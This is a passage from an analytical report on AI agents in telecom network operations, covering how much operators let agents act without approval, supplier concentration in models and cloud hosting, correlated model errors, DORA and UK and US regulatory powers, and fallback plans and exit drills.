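Nearly everyone who publishes these figures also sells something related to them. IBM and TCS sell automation projects, and Nvidia sells the chips. The software vendors Amdocs and Pegasystems sponsored the webinar for TM Forum's benchmark, *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). Staff from Huawei and China Mobile presented a later TM Forum report, *Autonomous Networks 2026*. These interests can bias the figures up or down. An operator gains from looking advanced, but a consultancy that sells modernisation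 gains from showing that its customers are behind, which may be one reason Accenture's figures are so low.

Vendor interest is easier to see in the claims that accompany the numbers. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* states that human error during change management causes the overwhelming majority of network outages, and presents automation as the remedy. ENISA's statistics on large European incidents don't support the claim about outages, because system failures have been the most frequent cause for years. The TM Forum article also cites operators' estimates that more automation would let them resolve 95% of trouble tickets without people.

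Almost a third of the TM Forum's respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations. Most were still planning to introduce AI agents.

### Advice, approved action and unapproved action

Operators' disclosures are more useful than the surveys because some describe what the software did and whether anyone approved it. Some of the systems they cover only advise, some make changes that a person approves, and some act alone.

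| Operator | What the software does | Who approves the action | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large Asia-Pacific operator that IBM does not name | Diagnoses faults in the radio network | Advice only | Not stated |
| Deutsche Telekom, network-wide agents | Repairs and adjusts several parts of the network | A person, for critical changes | Yes |
| Deutsche Telekom, RAN Guardian | Carried out more than 100 actions in its first month | Nobody | Yes |
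| T-Mobile US | Made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a storm in January 2026 | Apparently nobody | Not stated |
| TELUS, Canada | Reclaims unused internet addresses | Nobody | Not stated |
| Rakuten Mobile, energy saving | Switches antennas and cells off and on | Nobody | No |

T-Mobile's figure is about 300 times RAN Guardian's, and it comes from a system that may not use a language model at all. An industry-wide total of "autonomous actions" would consist mostly of conventional automation. T-Mobile made the adjustments to keep customers connected while more than a million homes and businesses had no power, when waiting for approval would have done some harm. But the company's chief technology officer gave only the number of adjustments, not how many were wrong.

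The TELUS program does a similar job to the cleanup program behind Cloudflare's February outage. Reclaiming addresses is riskier than it sounds, and a closed loop can be dangerous even without a language model.

Other operators publish results without saying who approved what. China Mobile says Level 4 operations centres cut back-office maintenance staff by more than 30% and average repair time by 30%. Telkomsel, in Indonesia, reported 12.6% less lost wireless traffic and 6% faster repairs in a trial. Both companies measured these benefits themselves, and neither gives an error rate.

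Michael Hanson, a senior director at Verizon, told IBM that people stay in the loop for decisions that are not yet deterministic. Once data shows that an action consistently produces the right outcome, Verizon automates it without requiring approval and monitors the results. This rule works well for scripts, but an AI agent also chooses when and where to act. Raising a link's routing cost may always work as intended while the agent still picks the wrong link, so Verizon would also have to collect data on the agent's choices.

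Cloud operators disclose less. Amazon's Kiro case shows that engineers there had let an agent act without a second person's approval, but not how common this was. The best usage data comes from programmers, who let Anthropic's coding agent act without individual approvals roughly twice as often once they had experience with it. If network engineers behave similarly, an operator may follow the approval rule it adopted at installation less closely over time.

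Many companies probably couldn't count their AI agents' unapproved actions if a regulator asked. In a 2026 survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency*, 68% of respondents could not clearly tell human activity from that of AI agents. The alliance is an industry association, and the survey was not about telecoms. But a telecom operator whose agents log in under engineers' names would have the same problem, and could only guess when answering a survey about its agents' autonomy.

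### Concentration at each layer

How many companies an agent depends on is easier to establish than how freely it can act, at least across the industry. No public source shows which model each network agent uses, so the figures below describe wider markets.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what companies spend on access to language models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which ranked first, and it mainly surveyed American businesses. The order of the three may well have changed since. The market is less likely to have become much less concentrated, because few companies can afford to train the strongest models.

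Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Telecom operators rely heavily on cloud hosting. The companies in IBM's survey had moved 49% of their network operations to cloud environments, though some of those clouds will be the operators' own.

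Nvidia designs most of the chips that run language models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, along with competing chips designed by Google and Amazon. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung make almost all of the world's mobile radio equipment. In countries that restrict Chinese suppliers, an operator may have only Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung to choose from.

Losing a supplier disrupts some layers faster than others. If a model provider goes offline, every agent that uses its hosted model stops within seconds. If TSMC stopped production, existing agents would keep running, and operators would face a shortage months later when they needed to add or replace servers. The withdrawal of an equipment supplier falls somewhere in between, because the routers keep running but no longer get security patches. Concentration in models and cloud hosting is therefore the more urgent problem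 for an operator that relies on an agent at night.

### One popular supplier, or one cloud behind several

Suppose ten network operators build repair agents on the same model. Each may have chosen sensibly, because the model scored best in the operator's own tests. But if the provider has an outage, all ten lose their agents at once, and if a new version starts confusing similar router names, all ten agents may make bad changes in the same week. Emergency calls would suffer most, because a phone that loses its own network can't fall back on a competitor's if the same mistake has taken that network down too.

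Five of the operators could use a different provider, but this works only if the two providers fail independently. Suppose each is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or almost nine hours. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If half of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud they both rent, that rises to more than four hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Microsoft and Amazon, among others, and a customer usually can't tell which cloud is handling a given request.

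Microsoft's outage in November 2026 showed on a small scale how different AI products can depend on the same supplier. ChatGPT and Claude both had trouble with the connectors that let them read a user's email and documents in Microsoft 365, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *微软突发，大面积宕机* (2026) that OpenAI warned that new connections might fail and the tools might not work, and that Anthropic traced its problem to an upstream supplier.

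Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations the outage affected, but the reported problems concerned the connectors, not the models. If a network operator's agent had been reading trouble tickets from a Microsoft mailbox, switching from one company's model to the other's would not have helped, because neither model could have reached the tickets.

Companies can also depend on the same physical site. In October 2026, a faulty underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the three data centres in Google's London region. This disrupted services for about six hours and affected customers including HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail, according to Haranas. In March, drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work elsewhere. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the European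 Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions. Network operators could follow the same advice, and they should include the inventories and ticket systems their agents read.

### Are a few large suppliers safer than many small ones?

A large cloud company can afford spare data centres, round-the-clock security staff and engineers who have seen most faults before, but a small one often can't. Splitting ten operators among ten small hosts might therefore cause more downtime in total than keeping them all on one large host. If each small host is down for 20 hours a year and the large one for five, the ten operators lose a total of 200 hours with the small hosts and 50 with the large one.

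Incident figures from finance give this argument some support. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under DORA, and its headline implies that about two-thirds of technology failures did not come from suppliers. *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third party. Banks seem to cause most of their own incidents. But these shares don't show whether banks or suppliers are safer, because they don't account for how much of the banks' technology the suppliers run. If a supplier ran a tenth of the systems and caused a third of the failures, its systems would be failing at a higher rate than the rest.

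The averages also don't show when the failures happen. With the large host, all ten operators fail in the same five hours, so their customers have no other network to use and the same few engineers have to help everyone. Five hours without any mobile network in a city is much worse than ten separate 20-hour failures if people can use a competitor during each one. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton and colleagues say their earlier work on cloud computing found that concentration had both benefits and systemic risks, and they think several large outages since then have confirmed the risks.

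An operator that looks only at its own downtime therefore has a strong case for using a large supplier, but that case is weak for a regulator that has to think about the whole country. The regulator still does not need to push operators towards small suppliers, because a large supplier with a fallback of a different kind would give most of the reliability without many operators failing at once.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

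A second model protects against an outage if it runs somewhere else. How well it also protects against a wrong diagnosis depends on how often both models misdiagnose the same fault.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one widely used set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

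This matters for any rule that allows a change only if two models agree. Suppose each model misdiagnoses 10% of faults and, when both are wrong, they identify the same wrong router 60% of the time.

| In 10,000 faults | Both models wrong | Same wrong router, so the change goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no check | – | 1,000 |
| Two models with unrelated errors | 100 | 60 |
| Two models that share half of their errors | 500 | 300 |

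The second model is worth having in either case. However, an operator that assumed unrelated errors would expect 60 bad changes and get 300.

Exam questions differ from network faults, and the models in both papers are now old. Results from the network tests are more mixed. In CTBench, the telecom benchmark, Codex's success rate halved when the evidence was indirect, while Claude Code's did not change, so their weaknesses are not identical. Overall, they solved 47.6% and 34.9% of its root-cause tasks, which means at least one of them solved between 47.6% and 82.5%. An operator could find out where its own pair of models falls in that range by testing both on the same past faults and counting how often both fail.

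Even that count misses errors from shared data. If the inventory holds an outdated router name, two models with nothing else in common will both use it. A fixed rule that the router must match the alarm, or a simulation of the change, is a better second check in such cases because it fails for different reasons.

### DORA's list of critical suppliers

The EU has one legal tool designed for system-wide dependence on technology suppliers, and its purpose is to protect the financial system. Under DORA, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate suppliers as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they start from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. They then apply four criteria: how much harm a large failure of the supplier would do,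 how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors, and how easily they could replace it.

The latest list, ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), has 19 names. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are listed for cloud services, and Equinix and InterXion for data centres. Accenture, Capgemini and Tata Consultancy Services are among the IT service companies. The list includes no specialist model developers, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is covered. Google trains its own models and sells them through its cloud business, so the model behind RAN Guardian comes from a designated group. It is unclear whether supervisors will examine the model or only the cloud service.

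Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Colt are also on the list. A lead overseer can request information from a designated company, inspect it and issue recommendations. Without any new law, the overseer could therefore ask Deutsche Telekom what its agents may change on networks that banks use. Financial supervisors hold this power, which may be the most direct one any EU authority has for addressing system-wide risk from a telecom operator's agents.

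At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that model developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. A company that is not on the list can apply to be added, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

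Designating a supplier would give regulators only limited control over it. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, an overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. Ignoring a recommendation carries no such fine, although national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the service as a last resort. PayTechLaw puts the oversight staff at around 30 people, fewer than two for each company on the list. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even where the list includes the providers' EU subsidiaries.

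The larger gap is that only the financial sector's dependence counts. If every mobile operator in Europe ran its network with the same model but few banks relied on it for anything critical, the model provider would not qualify. A bank that depends on the model through its cloud operator's agent might not know it, in which case its register won't show the link. The AI Act's category of models with "systemic risk" doesn't fill the gap either. It takes a model's reach into account, but the resulting duties cover evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports, and don't require a provider to keep the service running for customers who can't replace it.

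### British powers over suppliers

Britain's regime for critical third parties also covers only suppliers to the financial system. In January 2026, the Bank of England and the two British financial regulators signed an agreement with the EU authorities to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, so if either side designated a model developer as critical, the other would probably take notice.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go beyond finance. As introduced, it would let regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" if it directly supplies an essential service, a digital service or a managed service provider, and if an incident at the company could cause disruption with a significant effect on the economy or society. A model provider that sells to a cloud operator could qualify, but one that sells only to the operator's agent vendor could not, unless the vendor was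 itself a regulated managed service provider.

Ministers already have a stronger power for public telecom networks. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets them designate a vendor and restrict how operators use its goods and services, and in 2022 they used it to order the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Act's wording looks broad enough to include a hosted AI model. But ministers can use the power only on national security grounds, and they would need an unusual argument to use it against a trusted supplier just because too many operators had chosen it.

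### Should AI count as critical infrastructure in the United States?

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, as Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The new sector would cover frontier models, the data centres and chips that support them, and the platforms that provide them to customers. CISA would lead on cybersecurity. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that other sectors increasingly rely on the same few models, so a single attack could spread across several sectors.

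In America, designating a sector as critical infrastructure mostly brings help to its companies, which can receive incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. That could make an attack on a model provider less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't give a telecom operator a second supplier or oblige the provider to warn customers before changing a model. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to be covered eventually, perhaps within the existing IT and telecom sectors. Hayden also predicts that agencies will fight over jurisdiction, and notes that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status.

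Putting models into an existing sector seems more practical than creating a separate one, since the agencies and contacts are already there. A separate sector would make more sense if it came with duties. The proposal's case for one is based mainly on attacks, but a faulty model update would spread between sectors just as easily as an attack.

### Four fallbacks

Without waiting for any of this, an operator can arrange a second hosted model, keep an open-weight model on its own servers, keep engineers who can run the network by hand, and rehearse leaving a supplier. The first three help against different failures.

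| What goes wrong | Second hosted model | Local open-weight model | Engineers with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider is down | Works, unless both providers share a cloud | Works | Works, more slowly |
| A bad change cuts off outside connections | Fails | Works, if it has a separate management network | Works, if staff can reach the equipment |
| The usual model misdiagnoses a fault | Helps if its errors differ | Helps if its errors differ | Helps if engineers check the evidence themselves |
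| The inventory is wrong | Fails | Fails | May notice |
| A supplier withdraws or a government bans it | Works | Works, unless the ban covers that model too | Works |

Adding a second hosted model is inexpensive, but testing it properly requires a separate advice-only trial, which could take another 500 engineer hours. An operator might reasonably skip the full trial and limit the backup model to reading and advising. The operator should then plan for a backup that can diagnose problems but not repair them, which is still far better than having none.

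A local model is the stronger technical fallback for routing because it doesn't need the network it is repairing. But an operator may find during an emergency that nobody has loaded it for months, that its instructions refer to tools that no longer exist, or that its chips are in use for other work. The operator could catch such problems early by running the local model continuously on real alarms and comparing its answers with the main model's, which would also provide the count of shared errors.

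Manual operation is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on a language model, but automation erodes the skills it requires. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that operators should deliberately test human fallback. It gives the example of hospitals, where clinicians who no longer sort alarms themselves would be slow to do so when the software failed. The post offers no measurements, but during BT's emergency-call failure, staff didn't know a backup procedure when they needed it.

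Staff numbers matter as much as skill. Suppose a network has 120 faults a night and an engineer can deal with 12 by hand, so ten engineers can manage without the agent. If the operator cuts the team by 30%, about the cut China Mobile reports for its back office, the remaining seven can deal with 84 by hand. The other 36 faults wait until morning, and some of them get worse. The operator could accept this if it had decided in advance which faults could wait.

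Those engineers would also be left with the hardest failures. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises that go beyond their training. They propose limiting the systems' autonomy, with human oversight that varies with the task, the risk and the severity of the consequences. Their argument is conceptual and concerns AI in physical machines such as robots, but the fall in agents' scores on unfamiliar faults in SREGym is consistent with it. If agents handle the routine faults, engineers lose the practice that would prepare them for the rare ones, so an operator may need to leave some routine faults to people.

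Exit drills show whether these arrangements work. To simulate a short outage, the operator can switch off its agent without warning the night shift, first on a quiet night and later on a busy one, and compare repair times with those on a normal night. A separate drill should block the connectors and inventories that the agent reads, since a model that keeps running without this information may do more harm than one that has stopped. To prepare for the permanent loss of a supplier, the operator has to move a real task to the replacement and keep it there for several weeks. DORA requires banks to test exit plans for critical services, but no equivalent rule requires telecom operators to test whether they can manage without their models.

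The drills carry some risk, because a slow manual repair affects real customers. An operator can limit this risk by starting in one region and keeping the agent ready to resume. If repairs take four times as long without the agent, the operator learns the extent of its dependence at a time it chose, and can decide whether to hire engineers, improve its scripts or give the agent less of the work.
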